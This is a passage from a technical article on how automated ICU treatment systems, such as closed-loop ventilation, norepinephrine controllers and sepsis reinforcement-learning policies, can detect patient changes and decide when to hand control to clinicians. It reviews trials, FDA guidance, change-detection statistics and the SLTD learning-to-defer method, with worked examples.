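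Staff could take over whenever they were concerned about safety. In the closed-loop group, the median patient spent 96% of ventilated hours in the assigned mode. For a patient ventilated for 3.3 days (79 hours), the other 4% is about three hours, which could be a single emergency or several routine interruptions, such as a manual test of whether the patient could breathe without help. The figure also excludes changes that staff made without leaving the automatic mode, such as adjusting the oxygen target.

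In the trial protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) planned for staff to record every day how many hours the patient had spent in the assigned mode and why anyone had changed it. A change counted as a protocol deviation only if the patient spent more than half of the ventilation time in the wrong mode. A clinician could therefore take over for 30 of those 79 hours without a formal deviation. The daily reasons would be valuable evidence about handover, but neither the trial's abstract nor The Bottom Line's review reports them.

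The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes that automated ventilation is safe. That seems fair for this ventilator when experienced staff supervise it, but the trial compared the device plus its supervisors with conventional care. Deaths were similar in the two groups, which would mean that handover worked if staff caught the ventilator's mistakes in time, but not if the ventilator rarely made mistakes.

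The trial by Botta and colleagues also excluded some of the patients most likely to be difficult for the algorithm to manage. These included people with a body mass index above 40, recent removal of all or part of a lung, stiff or restricted lungs, or certain nerve and muscle diseases. They also included patients whose pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen, was known to be unreliable. The exclusions applied at enrolment, so patients could still develop problems later, and many must have changed considerably over several days of ventilation. The overall results don't show how the ventilator or the staff responded to those changes.

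The analysis excluded a further 313 of the 1,514 randomised patients, about one in five in each group, because the researchers did not obtain written consent in time.

### Norepinephrine after heart surgery

Desebbe and colleagues' norepinephrine trial is much smaller, but it gives a clearer account of overrides. They randomised 40 patients at one hospital in Lyon and studied 37 of them for two hours after heart surgery. The target mean arterial pressure was 65 to 75 mmHg. A closed-loop system set the norepinephrine rate in one group, and a nurse set it in the other. Each nurse looked after two or three patients, as was usual in that unit.

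The closed-loop system changed the rate a median of 581 times per patient, about once every 13 seconds, compared with 13 times for the nurses. Its patients spent 1.4% of the two hours with low blood pressure, compared with 12.5% for the nurses' patients, and about 95% within the target range, compared with 66%. Both groups received the same median total dose, 0.38 mg, so the benefit came from better timing. Complications and length of stay did not differ, but a trial this small and short was unlikely to detect a difference.

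The researchers planned how control would pass in both directions. Patients arrived from surgery with norepinephrine running through a vein in the arm. Over the first five minutes, staff turned this infusion down while the closed-loop system took over through a separate line. They kept the old line ready as a backup. Clinicians could override the system at any time if they thought it was managing blood pressure poorly. They could also give another vasopressor if safety required it, though this would count as a protocol failure.

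Nobody overrode the system, and it had no errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only 20 patients were on it. If the true chance of an override were 14% per patient, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none:

$$(1 - 0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05.$$

Alexandre Joosten, who helped create the system, was present for every patient treated with it. An ordinary night nurse might have used it differently. No clinician had to take over, so the trial doesn't show how well a takeover would have gone.

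The patients were also unusually predictable. They were sedated, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a weak heart, severe rhythm problems, poor kidney function or an infection before surgery. Three more left the study after randomisation because of complications before the two hours began. One had severely widened blood vessels and needed a second vasopressor, one had high pressure in the lung arteries, and one had developed an irregular heartbeat that the fluid-monitoring system couldn't handle. The exclusions were reasonable for a first ICU trial, but a good handover would matter most for patients like these. *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* later tested the same controller in 53 ICU patients who had just had high-risk abdominal surgery.

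### Good control can hide a sick patient

A closed-loop system can conceal the change that should prompt a handover. Desebbe and colleagues warn that a rapidly rising need for norepinephrine may mean that the patient is bleeding, the heart is failing or the blood vessels are widening. Repeated increases warn a nurse who is adjusting the drug by hand, but a closed loop makes them automatically and keeps the blood pressure normal. The FDA raises the same concern, because a device that keeps a measurement steady can also prevent the alarm on that measurement from sounding.

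Suppose such a system had been controlling the woman's norepinephrine as her heart weakened. At 14:00 the dose is 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and it doubles every two hours to keep her pressure at 70 mmHg. The pump's limit is 0.5. It reaches that limit after

$$2 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{0.5}{0.08}\right) \approx 5.3 \text{ hours},$$

or at about 19:15. Until then, an alarm set to sound below 65 mmHg stays silent. An alert for a doubled dose would sound at 16:00, more than three hours earlier. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the FDA recommends that devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. The alert wouldn't identify the cause, so a clinician would still need to examine her and probably scan her heart.

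### Advice that leaves no time to check

An algorithm that only gives advice falls under different FDA rules. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but only if it meets all four criteria. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or streams of signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a clinician's judgement without directing it, and must let the clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

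Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full the FDA's current guidance, which dates from January 2026. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review the reasoning. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared.

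The previous version (2022) treated urgency under the third criterion. Moving it to the fourth makes little practical difference, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

In the FDA's examples, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours can't. The woman's algorithm recommends one specific dose for a patient in shock, to be given over the next four hours, so it would almost certainly count as a device. The FDA makes an allowance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate,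 but doctors disagree about fluid in septic shock, and the allowance doesn't cover time-critical decisions.

A separate program that warned clinicians when to take over would probably be a device as well. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) classifies software as a device if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts a clinician to signs of deterioration, or if it raises an alarm for sepsis. A handover signal based on changes in the patient would do much the same job. Adding one to a treatment algorithm would therefore not remove the need for regulatory review, and the manufacturer would need evidence for the signal as well as for the doses.

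The FDA has not yet settled its approach to newer systems. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, a category that could include language models that propose sepsis doses. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's plan to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

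## How can a system tell that the patient has changed?

The woman's algorithm had no fault to detect at 20:00, so any warning would have had to come from her data. A program can compare her measurements with the records it learned from, compare her response to treatment with a forecast, or check how uncertain its model's predictions are for her. Each signal misses some changes and fluctuates even when nothing is wrong, so the system needs a rule for when a signal has risen enough to count as a warning.

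### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a new case resembles the cases a model learned from. A simple detector puts every variable on the same scale, measures how far the patient's state is from the nearest recorded states, and raises an alert if that distance is larger than it was for, say, 99% of past patients. It might flag the man with the bleeding ulcer, because his falling haemoglobin is unusual among patients with sepsis.

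With many variables, though, the detector can miss one dangerous value because the others are ordinary. The AI Clinician used 48 variables. Suppose for simplicity that they are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Patients' squared distance from the average patient then has a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 48} \approx 9.8$. If the man's haemoglobin is three standard deviations below average, it contributes 9 instead of the usual 1, and his total is about 56. That is within one standard deviation of the mean, so many ordinary patients score higher. The detector can also flag a patient unnecessarily, since a rare but harmless blood result may put the patient far from the records while the policy's advice is still good.

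### Keeping the patient in familiar territory

A policy's decisions can take a patient into states that the records hardly cover. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this during training. They first train a "guardian", a classifier that labels each combination of state and treatment as familiar or unfamiliar. In their theory, the guardian is the tightest boundary of a certain mathematical form that leaves out at most a chosen share of the recorded combinations. In their experiments, they instead use a simpler method based on how densely the records cover each region.

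They then use the records to build a model of how patients respond, and search for the policy that does best in that model while rarely leaving familiar territory. If $g$ is 1 for an unfamiliar combination and 0 for a familiar one, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^{\pi} \le b,$$

where $V_r^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ and $V_g^{\pi}$ is the expected number of unfamiliar steps (with later steps discounted). Ignoring the discounting, a limit of $b = 0.1$ means that at most one patient in ten enters unfamiliar territory at all. Yan and colleagues add limits for blood oxygen and urine output, and their reward is higher when a score of organ failure is lower.

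An older method, conservative Q-learning, discourages treatments that clinicians rarely gave but doesn't limit the states that follow. Yan and colleagues compared the methods on 18,923 ICU stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.789 | 4.86% |
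| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 0.909 | 5.53% |
| Model-based search | almost 0 | no estimate |
| Model-based search with guardian | 0.549 | 1.38% |

The guardian clearly kept the policies closer to the records. Without it, the policy from the model-based search almost never agreed with clinicians. The reported 78% reduction in estimated mortality is much less certain. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised estimated mortality, so the guardian alone can't explain the low figure in the last row. The clinicians' 6.32% mortality is also an estimate, and it is far below the 16.4% who died in the AI Clinician's test hospitals, though those were different patients. The data also came in four-hour steps, and Frost and colleagues found off-policy evaluation far too optimistic on records of this kind.

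The guardian does not hand over to a clinician. Yan and colleagues contrast it with "shielding" methods, which correct a program's actions as it runs, and they consider such corrections infeasible in medical treatment. A hospital could run the same classifier on each new patient state and call a clinician when the state is classified as unfamiliar, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

### Familiar readings, different response

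Both the distance detector and the guardian would probably have missed the change in the woman's heart. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates sensory anomalies, which alter what a program observes, from semantic anomalies, which alter how the world responds to its actions. A slipped pressure sensor would be a sensory anomaly. Her weakened heart is a semantic one because it changes $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The records contain many patients in septic shock with a blood pressure of 57 who received fluid, so neither her state nor her treatment at 20:00 looks unusual. The guardian's guarantees don't apply to her because they depend on patients still responding as they did in the records.

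A program needs a forecast to detect that a patient's response to treatment has changed. It can learn from past records to predict the next state from the current state and treatment, then compare each prediction with what happens. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "safety wrapper" for a component that makes this comparison while the system is running. Suppose the forecasts of the woman's blood pressure are usually off by about 4 mmHg. If the program predicted 67 mmHg for 20:00 and the reading is 57, the error is 10 mmHg, or 2.5 times the usual size.

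A large error could come from a change in the woman's heart, a kinked arterial line or a sedative that nobody entered in the record, and the error alone doesn't show which. The program also has little evidence about treatments the patient isn't receiving. She got only 150 mL of fluid between noon and 16:00, so her falling pressure that afternoon is weak evidence of how she would respond to 600 mL. Giving her 600 mL would be the clearest test, but that is the mistake a handover should prevent.

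*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) reports that how far ahead a program forecasts affects both which changes a detector can catch and how late it catches them. A five-minute forecast of blood pressure is usually accurate because little happens in five minutes. If the heart weakens slowly, each new forecast starts from the already lowered pressure, so the errors stay small. Errors in a four-hour forecast would show the decline more clearly, but only after four hours.

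Methods for detecting changes in a system's dynamics are improving. *DEEDEE* (2025) presents a detector that performed about as well as strong earlier methods and compared favourably with statistical change detectors. But the examples in this literature are changes in gravity, wind or tyre friction. Patients differ from one another much more than copies of a simulated robot do, so it is harder to establish what a normal response is.

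### Uncertainty in the learned model

Some models also estimate how uncertain their forecasts are. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSDT*, trained a neural network on ICU sepsis records to predict a patient's next state and the change in SAPS-II, a score of illness severity. They run the network ten times on the same patient and treatment, switching off a different random set of its parts each time. If the ten forecasts differ a lot, the training records probably did not determine the answer well. They add this spread to the random variation that the network predicts for such patients to get a single uncertainty score.

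Wu and colleagues use the uncertainty score to improve a treatment policy during training. For each recorded decision, the program compares doses close to those the clinician gave, plus the policy's own choice. It discards any option with an uncertainty score of 2 or more and picks the remaining option with the best predicted change in severity. The policy learns from that option only if its forecast is better than the forecast for the treatment the clinician actually gave. A high score at the bedside could in principle prompt a handover, but they did not build this feature.

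The uncertainty score can be low even when the model is wrong, because all ten runs come from one network trained on one set of records. If most recorded patients with the woman's readings improved after fluid, all ten runs will predict that she will improve too. A high score doesn't show why the forecast is uncertain, which matters for handover. An experienced clinician may know better than the model if the records contain few similar patients, but will find the decision just as hard if such patients respond unpredictably.

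### Faster alarms and false alarms

One large forecast error is weak evidence of a change. Even when STAR's ranges for insulin sensitivity work as intended, they miss about one value in ten. Deciding when a run of errors is convincing is a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, in which readings arrive one at a time from one probability distribution until an unknown moment, when the distribution changes. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after that moment while keeping false alarms below a set rate.

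Detecting a change quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after reading 500, which is too little to see on a graph. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would allow a faster response but gives a false alarm at reading 112. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes this trade-off as the essence of the problem.

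The monitor in this example is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which Page introduced. It adds up small pieces of evidence that would not be convincing separately. Let $z(t)$ be the latest forecast error in standard deviations, counted as positive when blood pressure is lower than predicted. Starting from $S(0) = 0$, the rule is

$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - k\big),$$

with an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum down at every step, so ordinary errors don't accumulate. The zero floor stops a long quiet period from building up a reserve that would delay a later alarm.

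Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect. This follows from comparing how likely a reading is after the change and before it. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean moves from 0 to $\delta$, the logarithm of that ratio is

$$\log \frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

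For a shift of one standard deviation, the evidence for a change from each measurement is exactly $z - 0.5$. CUSUM adds up this evidence and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

The table shows how this could work for the woman, using invented forecasts, a usual error of 4 mmHg, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$. The midnight row assumes that the algorithm kept the 20:00 decision and gave her the second 600 mL.

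| Time | Predicted pressure | Observed pressure | $z$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 66 | 67 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 16:00 | 68 | 64 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20:00 | 67 | 57 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 00:00 | 68 | 56 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The alarm sounds at midnight, four hours too late to prevent the second dose. A threshold of 2 would have sounded it at 20:00, but would also cause frequent false alarms. With $k = 0.5$, each patient would have one about every 39 steps, or six and a half days.

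### What the delay means at the bedside

SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables of how long CUSUM takes on average to signal a change. The figures below are for a one-sided test, which looks for a shift in only one direction, with $k = 0.5$ and a true shift of one standard deviation. The last two columns convert steps to time, assuming one reading every five minutes.

| $h$ | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect | Time between false alarms | Time to detect |
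|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117.6 | 6.4 | 9.8 hours | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 335.4 | 8.4 | 28 hours | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 930.9 | 10.4 | 3.2 days | 52 minutes |
| 6 | 2,553.1 | 12.4 | 8.9 days | 62 minutes |

Raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds two steps to the delay. Xie and colleagues give a lower limit on the delay for any rule, which CUSUM reaches as false alarms become rare. The limit depends heavily on the size of the change. At $h = 4$, a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 27 steps to detect, compared with 3.3 steps for a shift of two standard deviations.

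On a four-hour schedule, the same test with $h = 4$ takes about 34 hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation, nearly half of the 72 hours that many sepsis systems cover. False alarms would be rare, about one every 56 days per patient, but many patients would leave the unit or die before the test detected a shift. Five-minute data would cut the delay to about 42 minutes, but each patient would have a false alarm about every 28 hours. At that rate, a twelve-bed unit would have about ten false alarms a day if it tested every patient for shifts in one direction, and twice as many if it tested for shifts in both.

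A simple alarm limit, which uses only the latest reading, is slower than CUSUM to detect small shifts but slightly faster to detect large ones. With the limit set at 2.75 standard deviations to match the false-alarm rate of CUSUM with $h = 4$, it would take about 25 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation, three times as long as CUSUM. For a shift of three standard deviations, it would take 1.7 steps, compared with 2.2 for CUSUM. A hospital could sensibly use both, with the simple limit for sudden collapse and CUSUM for slower decline, although their false alarms would add up.

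### Bedside readings are not independent

All these figures assume that each error is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of bedside data. If blood pressure is lower than predicted at 14:00, because the patient is in pain or a nurse has just turned her, it will probably still be lower at 14:05. The sum then rises for reasons that have nothing to do with drift. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation fades steadily with time. The variance of a long running sum is then

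$$\frac{1 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 19$$

times as large as it would be for independent errors. Roughly speaking, 19 readings, or 95 minutes of data, contain as much information as one independent reading. False alarms would come much more often than every 28 hours, and raising the threshold to prevent them would use up much of the speed gained from frequent measurement.

The international standard for CUSUM, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, treats dependence between successive readings as a special situation. Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM that judges each reading in light of all the earlier ones. It needs one accurate model of how the patient's readings normally follow one another and another of how they would after the change. The second model is especially hard to supply for a deteriorating patient, because bleeding, heart failure and a new infection each affect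 the readings differently. Some versions search for the change that best fits the data, or average over many possible changes, but these usually need more computation at each step.

### The probability that a change has happened

Shiryaev approached the problem by asking how probable it is, given all the readings so far, that the change has already happened. Let $p_n$ be that probability after reading $n$, $\rho$ the chance of a change at each step, and $L$ how many times more likely the new reading is after a change than before it. The update is

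$$\tilde p = p_n + (1 - p_n)\rho, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{\tilde p L}{\tilde p L + (1 - \tilde p)}.$$

Suppose the probability that the patient has changed is 10%, the chance of a change is 2% per step, and the next reading is four times as likely if the patient has changed as if not. Then $\tilde p = 0.118$, and the reading raises the probability to about 35%. A second such reading raises it to 69%.

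Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold. With a 90% threshold, at most 10% of alarms are false if the model is right. Xie and colleagues report that, when readings are independent and their distributions are known, no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. A doctor may also find "a 69% chance that her response has changed" easier to use than a CUSUM score of 2.5. But that percentage depends on $\rho$, the hourly rate at which septic patients stop responding to fluid, which is not well established.

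### Switching between regimes

Shiryaev's rule covers a single change, but a patient can deteriorate, recover and deteriorate again. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep a running probability for each of several conditions, called regimes, and use these probabilities to decide when to consult an expert. Their experiments use temperature forecasts and simulated data, not patient data.

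At each step, their system either issues its own forecast or pays a fee to obtain and use an expert's. The fee does the same job as the handover cost $c$. The model has a shared state $g$, which affects the temperature and all the experts, and a private state $u_i$ for the drift of each expert $i$. The current regime $m$ determines how these states develop and how noisy the observations are. In the version used for the temperature experiments, the model is

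$$g_t = a_m g_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad u_{t,i} = b_m u_{t-1,i} + \text{noise},$$

$$r_t = \lambda_0 g_t + \text{noise}, \qquad d_{t,i} = \lambda_i g_t + u_{t,i} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the gap between a reference forecast and the actual temperature, and $d_{t,i}$ is the gap between expert $i$'s forecast and the reference. The reference is the last observed temperature. Montreuil and colleagues first put all the values on a transformed scale.

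They fit the model to an archive that contains every expert's past forecasts. Once the system is running, it observes the temperature after every step but sees an expert's forecast only if it has paid for that forecast. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data, updates its estimates of the states within each regime. Regimes that predicted the new data well become more probable.

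A forecast from one expert also provides information about the others. When expert $i$'s forecast arrives, the model revises its expectation $\mu_j$ for expert $j$ to

$$\mu_j^{+} = \mu_j + \frac{\sigma_{ij}}{\sigma_{ii}}\,(d_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of expert $i$'s gap and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between the two experts. If both variances are 4, the covariance is 3 and expert $i$'s gap is 2 units higher than expected, the estimate for expert $j$ rises by 1.5. Its variance falls from 4 to 1.75. The system can therefore keep track of experts it hasn't consulted for some time.

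It then chooses the option with the lowest expected total of squared error and fee, much as the X-ray program weighed errors against the cost of the radiologist's time. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the system's average total per decision approaches, over time, what it would be if the system made the best use of the same information. The proof requires at least some of the fitted models to be very accurate.

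In the experiments, the "experts" were four regression programs trained on earlier temperatures. Montreuil and colleagues compared their method with eight bandit algorithms, which learn the loss for each option from feedback (lower is better).

| Series | Fee | Cost of switching method | Lowest cost among the eight | Steps with a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.22 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 8 of 472 |
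| Jena | 0 | 2.502 | 2.768 | all 1,800 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 2.321 | 2.360 | all 1,096 |

The advantage is nearly 10% in Jena but under 2% in the other two cities. In Jena and Melbourne consultation was free and the system always used it, so those results measure how well it chose between experts. A second experiment in Jena more directly tested the decision to consult. As the fee rose from 0 to 0.8, 3.2 and 6.4, the share of steps with a consultation fell from 100% to 61%, 14% and 0%. The method had the lowest cost at every fee below 6.4 and tied with the best alternatives at 6.4.

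Montreuil and colleagues tested whether tracking regimes helps on simulated data, where they knew the true model. Removing the switching model raised the cost from 0.101 to 0.178, and much of the benefit of switching came in the 20 steps after each change. On data with no regime changes, including the switching model made almost no difference (0.116 compared with 0.114). So tracking regimes can help when conditions switch and the model of them is right, but an ICU would have to estimate that model from incomplete records.

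A more basic obstacle to using the method in an ICU is that calling a clinician changes the treatment and therefore the patient's next state, whereas consulting a forecaster doesn't affect the weather. Montreuil and colleagues draw this distinction. In weather forecasting, the next temperature reading also shows how good the system's own forecast was, even when the system used an expert's instead. But if a clinician takes over at 20:00, nobody observes how the woman would have done under the algorithm.

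### A real change is not enough

The switching method estimates whether the clinician would do better than the algorithm, which a change alarm does not. Suppose a change in the patient lowers the value of the algorithm's policy from 60 to 10, and an alarm correctly detects the change. If the value of the clinician's policy has fallen from 40 to 30, the system should hand over. But if the patient has developed a complication that the unit's doctors seldom see, the value of the clinician's policy may have fallen to 0, and a handover would make the expected outcome worse. An alarm can also miss a needed handover when the clinician would have done better from the first hour, because there is no change to detect.

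## When is handing over now better than handing over one step later?

The woman's doctors could take over at 20:00, or the algorithm could choose one more dose and they could take over at midnight. To choose between these, a handover rule has to estimate how the four-hour delay would affect her. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez built Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) around this comparison in *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), and revised the paper for a journal as *Learning-to-Defer for Sequential Medical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023).

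SLTD leaves the algorithm's policy unchanged. Joshi and colleagues point out that safety concerns may prevent changes to a policy already in use. They instead learn a separate rule for deciding, for every patient state and time step, whether the algorithm or the clinician should choose the treatment.

### Two futures that differ in one decision

SLTD compares a future in which the clinician makes the current decision with one in which the algorithm makes it. From the next step on, both futures follow the same handover rule, which determines at each step whether the algorithm or the clinician acts. Any difference in value therefore comes from the current decision and the state it leaves the patient in.

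In the earlier figures for the woman, 70 in 100 patients like her survive if the clinician takes over at 20:00 and keeps the case, and 55 survive if the algorithm carries on to the end. That gap of 15 overstates the urgency of handing over at 20:00, because the algorithm could still hand over at midnight. Suppose 64 would survive if it did. Waiting until midnight would then mean 6 more deaths per 100 patients, or a loss of 12 points of value. If a clinician taking over at midnight could undo all the harm from waiting, 70 would survive either way and there would be no reason to hand over earlier.

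The same comparison lets SLTD hand over before harm is visible. Another 600 mL of fluid might not affect any reward before midnight, so a rule based only on the next reward would leave the algorithm in charge. SLTD also counts later effects, including any damage the clinician can't reverse.

### The equations

Let $\pi_0$ be the clinician's policy and $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ the algorithm's. $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that treatment $a$ at step $t$ takes a patient from state $s$ to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $W_{t+1}$ is the value of following the mixture from the next step on. The values of the two futures are

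$$V_t^{\text{clin}}(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

$$V_t^{\text{alg}}(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{tar}}(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

These are Bellman equations, which split the value of a decision into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. They differ only in which policy picks the current treatment.

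SLTD hands over when

$$\Pr\big(V_t^{\text{alg}}(s) < V_t^{\text{clin}}(s) - c\big) > \tau.$$

Here $c$ is the handover cost and $\tau$ is the handover threshold. The probability reflects doubt about $P_t$, since nobody knows exactly how patients respond to each treatment. (One line of the pseudocode in the 2021 preprint has the inequality the wrong way round. A programmer who copied it would build a system that hands over when the algorithm is doing well.)

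If $g_t(s)$ is 1 when the rule hands over and 0 when it doesn't, the value of the mixture is

$$W_t(s) = g_t(s)\,V_t^{\text{clin}}(s) + \big(1 - g_t(s)\big)\,V_t^{\text{alg}}(s).$$

$W_t$ depends on the handover decision at step $t$, and that decision depends on $W_{t+1}$. The calculation therefore has to start at the end of the stay and work backwards.

### A separate model for each time step

SLTD learns $P_t$ from past records. It groups the recorded steps by time since treatment began and builds a separate model for each time step, so the same dose can have different effects early and late in the stay.

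When the states are discrete, the model is mostly counts. For each state and treatment, the program starts with a small imaginary count for every possible next state (a Dirichlet prior) and adds the number of recorded patients who moved to that state. This gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of transition probabilities is given the records. For continuous measurements, Joshi and colleagues use normal distributions with an uncertain mean and spread. They estimate the rewards in a similar way.

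Suppose a treatment can lead to a good state or a bad one, and each state's count starts at 1 before any patients are counted. If the records contain seven patients who received it, one of whom reached the bad state, the estimated risk of the bad state is $2/9 \approx 22\%$, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. With 70 patients, ten of whom reached the bad state, the estimate is $11/72 \approx 15\%$ and the standard deviation falls to 4 points.

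Using a separate model for each time step leaves less data for each model. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses sepsis records from 12,991 stays of ten four-hour steps each, with 1,000 states and 25 treatments. A single model for the whole stay would have an average of about five recorded steps for each combination of state and treatment, while each of ten separate models would have about half a step per combination. Many combinations in the separate models would have no records, so their posteriors would be the same as their priors.

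### The backward pass

There are infinitely many possible versions of $P_t$, so SLTD draws a sample of $K$ from the posterior. Each sampled model is a complete account of how patients might respond throughout the stay. Joshi and colleagues use $K = 200$. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Start with the last decision of the stay, after which there are no more rewards.
2. For each state, calculate the clinician's value and the algorithm's value in every sampled model.
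3. Find the share of models in which the algorithm's value is lower than the clinician's value minus $c$. If the share is above $\tau$, hand over in this state.
4. Use that choice to calculate $W$ in every model, then move back one step and repeat.

The handover decision has to be the same in all 200 models because nobody at the bedside will know which one is right. The result is a table with one entry for each state and time step, and the system looks up the patient's entry when a decision is due. With 200 models, the estimated probability has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

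A small example shows how later handovers affect the current decision. It uses the same scale as before, from −100 to 100, and sets $c = 3.5$. At the next decision, the patient will be in one of two states:

| Next state | Value if the algorithm acts | Value if the clinician acts | Who acts | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 90 | Algorithm | 90 |
| Bad | 40 | 60 | Clinician | 60 |

The bad state is worth 60 rather than 40 because the rule would call a clinician if the patient reached it, so letting the algorithm act now is less dangerous.

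### A worked case

Imagine that this patient is recovering from septic shock and needs a decision about fluid. In the bad state, fluid collects in the lungs. If the clinician decides now, the risk of the bad state is 5% in every sampled model. Leaving out immediate rewards and discounting, the clinician's value is

$$0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 60 = 88.5,$$

or 85 after the handover cost. For the algorithm's decision, ten sampled models disagree about the risk:

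| Algorithm's risk of the bad state | Number of models | Algorithm's value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 88.5 | Wait |
| 10% | 2 | 87 | Wait |
| 15% | 1 | 85.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 1 | 84 | Hand over |
| 25% | 1 | 82.5 | Hand over |
| 30% | 1 | 81 | Hand over |
| 35% | 1 | 79.5 | Hand over |
| 45% | 1 | 76.5 | Hand over |

Handover is better in any model that puts the algorithm's risk above about 16.7%, which five of the ten do. The estimated probability is therefore 0.5, and with $\tau = 0.6$ the system waits. But the average risk across the models is 20%, so the algorithm's average value is

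$$90 - 0.20 \times 30 = 84.$$

That is one point below the clinician's 85, so a rule that compared expected values would hand over.

The option of handing over at the next step reduces the advantage of handing over now from four points to one. Without that option, the algorithm would have to act in the bad state too, and that state would be worth 40. The average values would then be 80 for the algorithm and 84 for the clinician after subtracting the penalty for handing over.

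### What a probability threshold leaves out

The two rules give different answers because SLTD counts the models in which handover is better but doesn't account for how much better it is. Suppose the five models in which handover is better all predict a 100% risk. The algorithm's average value falls to about 74. On average, seven more patients in every 100 would die if the algorithm made the decision. The share of models in which handover is better is still 0.5, so with $\tau = 0.6$ the system still waits.

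The threshold can also trigger a handover because of a trivial difference. If the algorithm's risk is 17% in seven models and 5% in three, the probability that handing over is better is 0.7, so the system hands over. But after the handover penalty is included, the clinician is better by only 0.1 points in those seven models, while the algorithm is better by 3.5 in the other three. On average, waiting is better by about one point.

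Standard decision theory recommends the option with the higher expected value, however uncertain the estimates are. By that standard, SLTD makes the wrong choice in both examples. But a threshold is less affected by one extreme model, which can shift an average a long way. A hospital could limit both the probability and the average loss, and hand over if either exceeded its limit.

Joshi and colleagues do not consistently distinguish expected value from probability when they describe SLTD. *Interpretable learning-to-defer for sequential decision-making*, their workshop abstract, says that SLTD measures the expected value of deferring now versus later and tests whether delay could improve mean outcomes. The formal definition in their 2021 preprint instead uses the probability that deferring now is better than deferring later.

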